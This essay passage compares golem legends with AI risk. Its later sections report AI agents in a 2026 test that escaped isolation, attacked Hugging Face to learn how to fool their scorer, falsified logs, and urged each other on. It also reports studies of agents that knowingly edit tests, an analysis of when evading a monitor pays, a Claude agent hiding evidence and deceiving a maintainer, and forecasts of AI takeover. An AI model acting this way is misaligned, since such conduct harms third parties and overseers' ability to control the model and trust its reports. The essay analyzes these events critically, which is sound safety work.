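The legend fits much better later in the talk, when they ask how to feed a Gollem that has run out of data. They answer that the model can generate its own. It produces a large amount of text, keeps whatever improves its score on a test, and trains on that. They add that AI can speed up code, including the code it runs on, and conclude that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons but "AI makes stronger AI". The golem of Chelm similarly grew stronger every day without anyone adding clay.

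*GPTs and other gollems* (December 2023) accuses Harris and Raskin of confusing language models with social media. One of their slides gives the Gollem the goal of increasing its capabilities and entangling itself with society. The critic replies that a social media feed does have a goal, because its designers built it to hold people's attention, and every "like" or lingering glance helps it do so, but that a language model has no equivalent of the "like" button. Once trained, it returns an output for each input, much as a line fitted to data returns a prediction. The critic concludes that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a screwdriver or a ladder.

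The objection is a fair criticism of the slide but less so of the talk. Harris and Raskin say that the new AI is "not even optimizing for anything in particular". They mostly blame the race between companies to put it into everything before anyone knows whether it is safe, and that race could do a lot of damage even if the models were only tools. A language model with no goals of its own could also still be like a golem, since Weisel's servant had none while it was carrying water, and people still had to run for the rabbi.

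The critic's description is also out of date. Developers now give language models goals and let them work as agents, which, unlike a screwdriver, take a series of actions without waiting for a person. Hollander (2026), a rabbi, writes in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* that 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in planning and carrying out an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that they took steps to avoid detection by people.

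### Rosen's four camps

Michael Rosen, an attorney and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, uses the golem to argue for building AI. His essay *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (Rosen, 2025), adapted from his book *Like Silicon from Clay*, sorts people in the AI debate into four camps by whether they think AI systems are becoming independent of their makers ("Autonomists") or remain extensions of them ("Automatoners"), and by whether they expect good or bad results. It matches each camp with a figure from Jewish tradition.

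| Camp | Some of Rosen's examples | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive Autonomists | Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen | The golem that protects Prague |
| Negative Autonomists | Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky | The "golem-gone-bad" |
| Positive Automatoners | Orly Lobel, Yasuo Kuniyoshi | The maggid, a spirit that inspires scholars |
| Negative Automatoners | Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus | The dybbuk, a spirit that possesses people |

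The two spirits, the maggid and the dybbuk, are less familiar than the golem. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of a standard code of Jewish law, said that a maggid visited him at daybreak and promised him success. A dybbuk torments the person it enters and, in Rosen's account, magnifies that person's faults. To expel it, a rabbi and his congregation must first identify the fault. Rosen compares this to finding and removing the human prejudices in an AI system's training data.

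That comparison works quite well for bias, but less well for the people Rosen puts in the camp. Chomsky and Gary Marcus complain that language models don't understand what they produce, but a dybbuk does understand, since it is often the soul of a dead person. Rosen also includes the United Kingdom's patent office, which refused to register an AI system called DABUS as an inventor. The office doubted that a patent would motivate a machine to invent, a concern that has little to do with fear of AI.

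The golem is just as hard to place. Rosen assigns the good golem to the people who think AI is becoming independent, but he describes it as fulfilling the Maharal's orders. He defines an automaton as a lifeless robot that follows its developers' orders, so the same golem could represent the opposite camp. In the version he retells of the golem-gone-bad, the golem becomes curious about its abilities and gradually starts to defy the Maharal. In Weisel's story, the cause is a forgotten slip of parchment, and the golem shows no curiosity or gradual change. In Rosen's other example, an eighteenth-century legend, a rabbi destroys his golem before it has disobeyed, because its growing strength frightens him.

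Rosen draws four recommendations from all this:

1. Welcome the development of AI, as the makers of golems welcomed theirs.
2. Hold developers to ethical standards, as the medieval makers had to purify themselves, but make the standards voluntary.
3. Remove human prejudices from the machines, so that they act as maggids and not as dybbuks.
4. Build in a "kill switch", because the Maharal could end his golem's life when he had to.

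The second recommendation has the weakest connection with its source. Eleazar of Worms did tell the makers to purify themselves, but he also forbade them to work alone, and Rosen quotes both rules. The rule against working alone could just as easily support outside inspection. Rosen bases his argument against regulation mainly on business history. Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI have lobbied for rules, as Facebook and Ford did before them, and he suspects that large companies want rules that hold back their competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with his evidence that voluntary standards could work, which consists of promises from OpenAI and Google.

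The kill switch raises a similar problem. Rosen supports it by citing a 2024 proposal for AI chips that could prove they were operating legitimately and shut down if they were not. In the passage he quotes, regulators would check the chips and disable them. This would give a government considerable power over AI companies, and Rosen does not explain in his case for voluntary standards why he accepts that power here.

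In *The Golem in the Machine*, a review of Rosen's book, Arthur Herman is "intrigued, but not convinced". He finds the book's conclusion, that our better angels must overpower our darkest instincts, no more insightful than what people usually say at AI policy summits. He also complains that Rosen draws on Kabbalah and folklore but leaves out mainstream Jewish and Christian teaching, and says very little about China. In Herman's own version, America's AI industry is the golem, waiting to serve and protect; China is the dybbuk; and the maggid may be the "Judeo-Christian ethos".

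His version is as easy to construct as Rosen's, which is a problem for both. Someone who already favors American AI can choose the golem that protected Prague, and someone who fears AI can choose the one that wrecked the street. The legend can vividly illustrate either opinion, but it doesn't help an undecided reader choose between them.

### Two golems for one alignment problem

Other Jewish writers connect the golem directly with alignment. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, published in the Atlanta Jewish Times, Rabbi Richard Baroff describes golems that take instructions too literally because they have no sense of context, and calls this "an example of the alignment problem". He asks how we can be sure that machines understand both what we are telling them to do and what we don't intend, and whether we could correct them in time or turn them off as Rabbi Loew did his golem.

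Aish's *AI and the Golem* uses the golem that turns violent to represent the alignment problem. It also compares a golem's unchecked growth to AI systems copying themselves onto new servers to avoid deletion.

These two golems have almost opposite faults. A literal golem does only what its master said, whereas Weisel's goes on a rampage that no one ordered. More precise instructions would help only with the literal golem. Baroff moves from the golem that lacks common sense to the one that Rabbi Loew had to turn off, but doesn't remark on the change.

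His wording also makes alignment mainly a matter of understanding. But a machine could understand an instruction very well and still act on some other goal, as in Yampolskiy's example of the machine that fixes smiles on people's faces. Baroff's questions about correction and shutdown are more useful because they matter whatever causes the trouble.

Aish's comparison of self-copying AI systems to the growing golem of Chelm has a different problem. Aish says that AI systems copy themselves "if tasked with self-preservation", so the copying is a means to a goal that people gave them. Nobody asked the golem to grow, and its growth left Elijah with one very large golem, not several.

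### A golem that can talk

Rava's man could not answer when spoken to, as any chatbot now can, and several writers have discussed what this difference implies. Mitch Marcus, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* that the golem and ChatGPT are opposites, although he considers both highly dangerous if misused. The golem could think but not speak, whereas ChatGPT speaks but, in his view, doesn't think. He also contrasts the word "truth" on the golem's forehead with ChatGPT's use of word probabilities, in which truth plays no part.

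Marcus explains the probabilities with an exercise he used to set his students. They counted how often each word follows "upon a" in a large collection of text, then divided by the number of times "upon a" occurs. This estimates the chance that a given word, such as "time", comes next. With such estimates for every pair of words, a program can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion sequences of three. A program that looks back at a few words of Shakespeare can write lines such as "Will you not tell me who I am?" ChatGPT takes thousands of earlier words into account and uses a neural network instead of a table of counts.

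He argues that such a system cannot reason, and expects it to fail at simple word problems about apples unless it has seen many similar ones. Language models have since become very good at much harder mathematics, so his conclusion was wrong. His mistake was to infer how the system works from what it produces. Describing its output as "the next word" doesn't rule out reasoning, because a program may have to work out what follows from the previous lines of a correct proof to predict the next one.

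His point about truth has held up better. When he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it included a Stanford doctorate he didn't have, because "Stanford" is a likely word at that point in an academic's biography. But his contrast with the golem depends on a pun on *emet*, the Hebrew word for "truth". The word keeps the golem alive, but no version of the legend presents it as making the golem honest.

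The Kabbalists who tied speech to reason would have found Marcus's golem, which thinks but does not speak, as strange as his ChatGPT, which speaks without thinking.

Beyond Berlin's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* treats the golem's silence as a safety measure. In its retelling, the Maharal brings the clay to life and tells it that it will not be able to talk, because that gift is God's alone. Beyond Berlin argues that he withheld speech because a creature that spoke perfectly would be impossible to tell from a person, and that people have given speech to today's AI anyway.

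This presents an inability as a prudent decision. The real Maharal thought that Rava lacked the power to make his man speak. The argument's advice about AI doesn't depend on the history, however. Some people now form attachments to chatbots, and developers could make their products sound less human. But they could not withhold speech from a language model, because its function is to produce language.

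The essay also compares *Sefer Yetzirah* with a language model, because both combine a fixed set of signs. It raises the possibility that there is "only one way to generate language" and that both the mystics and the engineers found it. The resemblance is limited, because the book joins every letter with every other and treats all pairs equally, so its combinations would be mostly gibberish. A language model is useful because it has learned from human writing which combinations people are likely to use.

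### AI that builds its successor

Beyond Berlin takes its title from a paper that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published on June 5, 2026. The paper discusses *recursive self-improvement*, the repeated redesign that would drive an intelligence explosion. By then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. The paper describes three possible futures. Progress may level off, which the paper describes as unlikely. AI may keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction. Or AI may take over the design of its successors entirely, in which case any flaw in its alignment could grow with each generation until people lose control.

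Beyond Berlin compares the paper's call for caution to the Sabbath, when the rabbi stopped his golem because "creation, too, needs to pause". In the words the essay quotes, however, Anthropic asks only that the world have "the option" of slowing down or pausing.

The comparison leaves out the main obstacle to a pause, which is that rivals might not stop. The Maharal could stop his golem every Friday because no rival's golem kept working through Saturday. Anthropic's paper explains that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carried on while the others paused could take the lead. A pause would need agreed rules for when it starts and ends, and someone to judge whether everyone is following them. Beyond Berlin does recognize the competitive pressure. It points out that Anthropic applied to go public in the same week, at a possible valuation of a trillion dollars,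 and explains that if the company stopped, a less careful one might take its place.

No golem in the older legends makes another golem. Wiener brought self-copying machines into the comparison, discussing them in the same book in which he called the machine the golem's modern counterpart. The legends come closest to the idea of a successor in a parable told by the creature that Jeremiah and Ben Sira made. Concerned for God's standing, the creature describes an architect whose pupils take his customers. An AI system that designs its successors would extend that chain by a step, putting human beings in the architect's place.

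*Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the Golem Be Stopped?"), by Zsuzsa Szentgyörgyi in the Hungarian newspaper *Népszava* (September 2026), is less about what the machines are like than about the people who profit from them. Szentgyörgyi retells the story of the forgotten slip of parchment and writes that those in charge of AI are not at all saintly compared with the rabbi of Prague. But she bases most of her argument on Karel Čapek's 1936 novel *War with the Newts*, in which people keep breeding and equipping intelligent newts because the newts' labor is so profitable, and ignore every warning until it is too late.

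She needed the second story because the golem's owner does not run a business. Weisel's rabbi saves on wages, but he loses very little by giving up his servant after one fright. Companies building data centers with their own gas-fired power plants have much more to lose by stopping.

Szentgyörgyi claims that nobody can restrain the pursuit of profit and power, but her own examples make this doubtful. She lists earlier inventions that frightened people, such as trains and cars, and notes that many rules now make them safe to use. Those rules also restrained profitable industries. She could reply that people had decades to write them, whereas AI is changing much faster, which would be a stronger argument than the one about profit.

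### Whom to blame

In *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026), Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss describes addressing a discussion at the Vatican on behalf of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. He began with the Maharal and the golem, which he calls "the original robot". He also says that the legend explicitly influenced Čapek's *R.U.R.* Beyond Berlin reports Čapek's remark that the robot is the golem made flesh by mass production.

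In November 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI researchers that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or a legal identity could hide human responsibility and leave people who are harmed to confront a faceless entity. The Argentine writer Joan Cwaik took up the warning in *El golem no contestaba* ("The Golem Didn't Answer", Perfil, 2026). Cwaik writes that when the golem of Prague breaks things, nobody thinks of putting it on trial, and that the blame belongs to the rabbi, who made it and failed to turn it off in time.

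Cwaik was thinking of a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to give legal personality to companies run by AI. Cwaik concedes that the idea makes sense in accounting terms, because a company with assets can pay compensation, but he objects that it would draw attention away from the people who programmed the system. A law could, however, make the company pay and still hold those people liable, so his objection applies to using legal personality to shield them, not necessarily to legal personality itself.

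Cwaik also reads a little more about responsibility into the legend than it contains. In Weisel's story, the rabbi keeps his post, and nobody puts him on trial either. Cwaik thinks Rabbi Zeira returned Rava's man to dust because a maker cannot delegate responsibility to what he has made. The Talmud doesn't give this reason, and the man had done nothing that anyone needed to answer for.

*Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* describes an Israeli patent case that gave credit to an AI's maker, much as Cwaik assigns blame to the maker. An official named Alon had to decide whether a machine could receive a patent, and asked for guidance from Jewish law. Michael Vigoda, the director of the Jewish Law Division, compared AI to things that produce something for their owner, such as servants, pigeons and interest on money, rather than to the golem. He concluded that whoever creates an AI owns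 what it invents. Alon refused the patent. If makers can claim an AI's inventions, it seems they should also be responsible for the damage it causes.

"Behind every golem there is a rabbi," Cwaik concludes, but an AI system has many people behind it. In *AI and Religion*, Dave Moskovitz (2026) holds many of them responsible. If an autonomous weapon running on Elon Musk's Grok model kills someone, he says, Musk and his shareholders have killed too. He says the same of OpenAI's employees if ChatGPT advises a teenager to take her own life, and he holds anyone who trains or prompts a group of agents to hack a bank partly responsible. The last case is straightforward, because that person wanted the crime. But a shareholder may own a tiny fraction of the company and know nothing about the weapon, so Moskovitz would need some way to divide the blame. There is none in the legends, since the rabbi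 is usually maker, owner and user at once.

In *The Real Danger of AI*, Paul Socken, a retired professor, warns that people will read summaries in place of books and lose the ability to tell human expression from a machine's. "The problem, though, is not AI, The Machine, The Golem," he writes. "It is us." His golem has power over people only because they have stopped reading properly, so they can disable it by reading properly again. This may be good advice, but it would do nothing about a system that had escaped its developers' control.

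Hollander criticizes much of the Jewish discussion of AI, in classes and sermons, for dwelling on what it means to be human and on what people can do that machines cannot. He considers those questions worthwhile, but wants Jewish communities to campaign for AI safety regulation as they have for civil rights and climate action. Rosen, who draws the most detailed policies from the golem legends, would oppose many of the laws such a campaign might produce.

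## What goes wrong in the stories and what goes wrong with AI

People who compare AI to a golem tend to choose the golem story that supports their existing opinion. A more informative approach is to take each cause of danger in the stories, find the nearest concern about AI, and check both against what AI systems have recently done.

| What goes wrong in the story | Nearest concern about AI | How close the match is |
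|---|---|---|
| The golem of Chelm keeps growing | Rising capability | Good, except that AI doesn't grow by itself |
| The rabbi of Prague forgets to take out the shem | Lapses in oversight | The closest of the four |
| Yossele pours water until someone stops him | Misspecified goals | Good for older programs, poor for language models |
| People may revere the scholars who made a man | Undue deference to machines | Loose |

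### Four causes of danger

AI companies are in much the same position as the owner in Chelm, whose servant's strength made it both useful and dangerous. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his warning that a rapid acceleration in capabilities could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

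But Elijah's golem grew on its own, whereas models become more capable largely because companies train new ones. Christiano therefore has a remedy that Elijah lacked. In the November 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he recommended "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behavior, which could make them harder to assess than the height of Elijah's golem.

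In the story of the forgotten Sabbath, the safeguard works and the owner uses it every week until he forgets once. His lapse doesn't depend on magic, so the story applies easily to any organization with a safety routine.

Yossele floods the house because his order doesn't include a stopping point. Early game-playing programs failed in a similar way. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI post from December 2016, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it scored points by hitting targets along the way, so it hit the same targets over and over. Like Yossele, the program acted on its instructions, in this case a score to maximize, without understanding their purpose.

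The midrash about Jeremiah and Ben Sira is the weakest match. Their creature fears that people will honor two scholars in place of God, while the usual concern about AI is that people will defer to the machine. Wiener, for example, worried that officials would let a supposedly objective computer decide on war. In both cases the harm comes from people's attitudes, even if the creature or machine does nothing wrong. A closer modern equivalent would be a public that trusted AI companies on every subject because of what they had built.

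### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented recent case of AI agents escaping their developers' control. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

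OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198, about 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

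OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Hollander's figure of 1,200 is the number of agents who used the board, of whom only about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. They apparently joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives this as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks, or for passwords and computing resources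 to share.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. That fits the first days, when some agents were looking for answers on other companies' systems. But OpenAI also says that most agents already had the correct flag, so they can hardly have been looking mainly for answers by the time hundreds of them joined in. The investigators' explanation seems to fit the attack as a whole better.

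The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it on the first day and passed without attacking another company.

Greenblatt adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They put considerable effort into falsifying their own records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, but they were trying to fool the scorer. This is a little reassuring about their motives, but people have to read the records too, and false records can mislead them whatever the motive.

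The investigation covered only July 7 to 13, and some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read in the time, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They relied on these agents without revering them. If people come to defer to machines, having too much to read may be a more common reason than awe.

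### Which routine lapsed

OpenAI had a safeguard that would probably have caught the agents, but it did not use it on these tests. The safeguard is a set of automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI was already using them on many of its training runs. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

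There were earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. Their staff rebuilt the affected software, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

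This is much like the story of the forgotten shem, with two differences. Weisel's rabbi forgets a routine he has always kept, whereas OpenAI had never extended its routine to these tests. The rabbi also learns of the rampage almost at once, because people run to tell him, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced that someone had broken in.

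More importantly, the lapse at OpenAI doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. In Weisel's story, leaving the shem in sets off the rampage, but a monitor that isn't running only allows misbehavior to continue.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The agents got into trouble because they thought well beyond their instructions, even guessing, wrongly, how the scorer would judge them, and not because they were too literal. A golem as literal as Yossele, told to exploit a weakness that could not be exploited, would have kept trying until someone stopped him, which would have wasted electricity but hurt nobody.

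Many of them also knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this. When METR (2025) catalogued cheating in its own tests, it concluded that AI systems are aware that users don't want them to cheat "and cheat anyway". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents could cheat by editing a test, or by writing a program that handled only the cases the test covered. In 97 percent of the episodes where an agent cheated, it acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions, and in 35 percent it considered whether anyone would catch it. This makes the cheating hard to explain as a misunderstanding. The figures leave out the honest episodes, so they don't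 show how often agents cheat. One model, GPT-5.6, never edited a test.

AI models still misunderstand things. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that leading models often earn high visible scores while doing badly on a safety objective hidden from them, and that some of their apparently safe behavior comes from misunderstanding the situation. The recent models closest to a literal golem may be those in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which learned in simulated institutions to defeat the purpose of a rule while "remaining formally compliant". Even these models are more like a lawyer looking for loopholes than like Yossele, who didn't know that the order had a purpose.

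Understanding an instruction is different from caring about it, as the debate over the Golem Genie showed. The newer work suggests how training could produce an AI that understands without caring. Developers now train agents largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

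To see how this can go wrong, suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 points for getting caught, but keeps the points for the task even if it is caught.

- An agent that follows the rules completes the task 20 percent of the time, so it averages 2 points.
- An agent that breaks them completes it 90 percent of the time, for an average of 9 points. If the monitor catches a quarter of violations, it loses 5 of those and averages 4.

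Training will then favor breaking the rules unless the monitor catches more than 35 percent of violations. If the task can't be done honestly, following the rules earns nothing, and the monitor has to catch more than 45 percent. The agent may also learn to hide violations better. If the monitor catches only 10 percent, breaking the rules earns an average of 7 points. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, because the agent learns to treat safety rules as obstacles when it should treat them as evidence of what people want.

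The argument fits the Hugging Face case well, particularly the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, and that the training had then reinforced it. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack, which is fair, since it is reconstructing the cause afterwards. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports something similar in other companies' products. On hard programming problems, nearly every model tested searched for an existing answer, even though the test environment contained none. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" that models pick up in training environments where answers leak.

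Christiano and Hinton raised the same worry in Toronto. According to the paraphrase in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), training on human ratings gives an AI system an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

Some agents, though, found the message board, saw what the others were doing and left. One of them wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Training incentives can explain why cheating becomes more common, but not why one agent refuses and another joins in.

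### A formula and a training run

Golem makers know which letters or name bring the golem to life, but in the Chelm story nobody seems to know for certain why it grows.

AI developers know their training procedure just as well, but they don't write the behavior it produces. OpenAI, for example, had trained some of its models to work in teams through an approved tool. It believes that agents without the tool generalized from this training and found their own channels, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI recognized how much this behavior had increased during training only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

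Its later experiments show the limits of this kind of knowledge. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That result is very useful, but it measures the model's behavior in one setting, and someone has to repeat the tests for each new model and setting.

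### What the golem lacks

Most golems cannot speak, so they cannot persuade anyone. The main exception is the man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made. He persuaded them to unmake him. Christiano fears that an AI system could instead use persuasion against a company or government. He said it could "recruit human allies", set people with conflicting goals against each other, and make it unclear who was responsible for what was happening.

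His example, which Field reports, was a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of its actions, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. A golem might have used force against the maintainer, but it could not have carried out this kind of deception.

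Agents can persuade each other too. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

The golem also cannot learn, as Scholem noticed, and when it sinks back into clay it leaves nothing behind for the next one. The July agents could even learn from one another's work, because discoveries stayed on the message board after the agent that made them stopped running.

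The rabbis in the legends rarely have more than one golem at a time, and no two golems ever plan anything together. Most of the agents in the attack ran on copies of a single OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5 percent of the activity. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator. When Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with it. The investigators think the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

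Finally, no golem maker races a rival to build something dangerous. Christiano described developers who keep going because "if I don't do this, someone else will", and warned of a "race to the bottom". In one of the cases that worries him most, the United States decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology, and must choose between continuing anyway and watching the other country go ahead.

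Christiano's forecasts depend mostly on these missing features. He told his audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent.

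These are one expert's judgments, and the Hugging Face attack supports only part of them. It showed that agents can organize themselves in large numbers, break rules they understand and get into well-defended systems. But their goal was to pass a test, and the attack did not show them trying to rule anyone. Christiano could answer that a more capable group with an equally trivial goal might still find people in its way, and the attack makes that easier to believe.

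### Whether to picture a creature at all

All these comparisons assume that an AI system can sensibly be compared to a creature. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this is the basic mistake. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter similarly draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the workers who rated the model's answers.

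On this view, people see an agent because stories have always used imaginary agents to teach them. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit", and the golem would fit on that list. They object to seeing chatbots as agents because it distracts from questions about power and money, such as how much the owners of a model can take from the people whose writing went into it. They also note that societies built institutions to restrain earlier technologies, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking.

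Their approach can explain a misspecified goal without invoking a creature. Prices leave out the damage from carbon emissions unless a government adds it with a tax. Before 2008, central banks watched a few important variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building. A score that counts the tasks an agent completes but ignores how it completes them has the same kind of gap.

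The objection is weaker against agents than against chatbots. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues allowed that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents, but held that language models were no more agents than library card catalogs were. Sixteen months later, agents built on language models worked for days on projects of their own, checked each other's results and took what OpenAI calls "dangerous actions that no human directed".

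Yet the July agents did not look much like a golem either. They had a coordinator, assignments, requests for permission and a right of veto. One asked for the team's consent to send a polite email to the owner of some data, and another refused on ethical grounds while the break-in continued. Anyone who has studied how a bureaucracy can follow procedure carefully while being reckless about its purpose would recognize this, and might understand it better than someone who knew only the golem legend.

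## Whether an AI system can be stopped as a golem is

In the older legends, someone always turns the golem back into clay, using one of four methods with quite different requirements.

| Method | What it takes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | A few words from someone with the power to give them | Nothing, in the Talmud's only example |
| Reversed letters | The creation ritual, performed backwards | It is slow and needs great learning |
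| Erasing the aleph | A hand on the golem's forehead | The golem grows too tall, or falls on its maker |
| Removing the shem | A hand at the golem's mouth or forehead | The owner forgets, or gets hurt |

Reversing the letters is a method suited to a golem that is lying still. Sapir describes a version of the ritual in which reciting the alphabet 441 times would not be enough. Nobody could finish that while a golem was pulling up trees, and the Maharal in Rosenberg's book uses the method only on a golem that is asleep. Removing the shem is much quicker. Weisel's rabbi also does it every Friday, so he regularly finds out whether it still works.

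All four methods assume that there is one golem, that someone nearby knows how to end it and can get close enough, and that it stops at once. This person need not be the maker, since Rabbi Zeira unmade a man whom Rava had created. The Chelm stories show that meeting these conditions can be difficult or dangerous. Arnold's rabbi knows what to do but can't reach the letter until he tricks the golem into bending down. The golem then collapses instantly and kills him, whereas a slower collapse might have given him time to step aside. In the passage that Sapir quotes, Elijah has to summon "enough courage" before he tears the parchment away, so someone can hesitate to use even a reliable method.

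### Withdrawing a hosted model

The companies behind the leading American models mostly keep them on their own servers. A customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Tech Policy Press points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models never leave the United States, and that only access to them crosses borders. Because the company runs every copy of the model, it can end everyone's use of it by refusing requests.

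On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Researchers at Amazon had reported a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which raised fears about cyberattacks. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

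Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the company complied within hours.

This was a little like Rabbi Zeira's command, since an outsider gave an order and something other people had made stopped working. But Rabbi Zeira's words acted on the man directly, while the government's order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. The shutdown was also cruder than the government intended, because officials wanted a ban on foreigners and the only switch Anthropic could use in time turned the models off for Americans too.

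Anthropic hadn't destroyed the models, so it could restore them, much as the rabbi puts the shem back after the Sabbath. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the risk the Amazon researchers had found. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

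The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. But it is weak evidence about loss of control, because the worry was about what people might do with the models, and the models did nothing to stay in service.

This case also differs from the legend because there was more than one golem. An analysis in Lawfare reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If those capabilities were the danger, much of it remained available from Anthropic's competitors. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because no formal testing or agreed threshold lay behind it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes a broader complaint by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI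 but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The legend doesn't raise this problem, because the rabbi of Prague owns the golem and answers to nobody.

Loveless gives the best defense of acting anyway. If officials believed that a jailbreak could put dangerous capabilities in foreign hands, it made sense to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good rule as long as a mistaken stop does little harm.

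### What stopping costs

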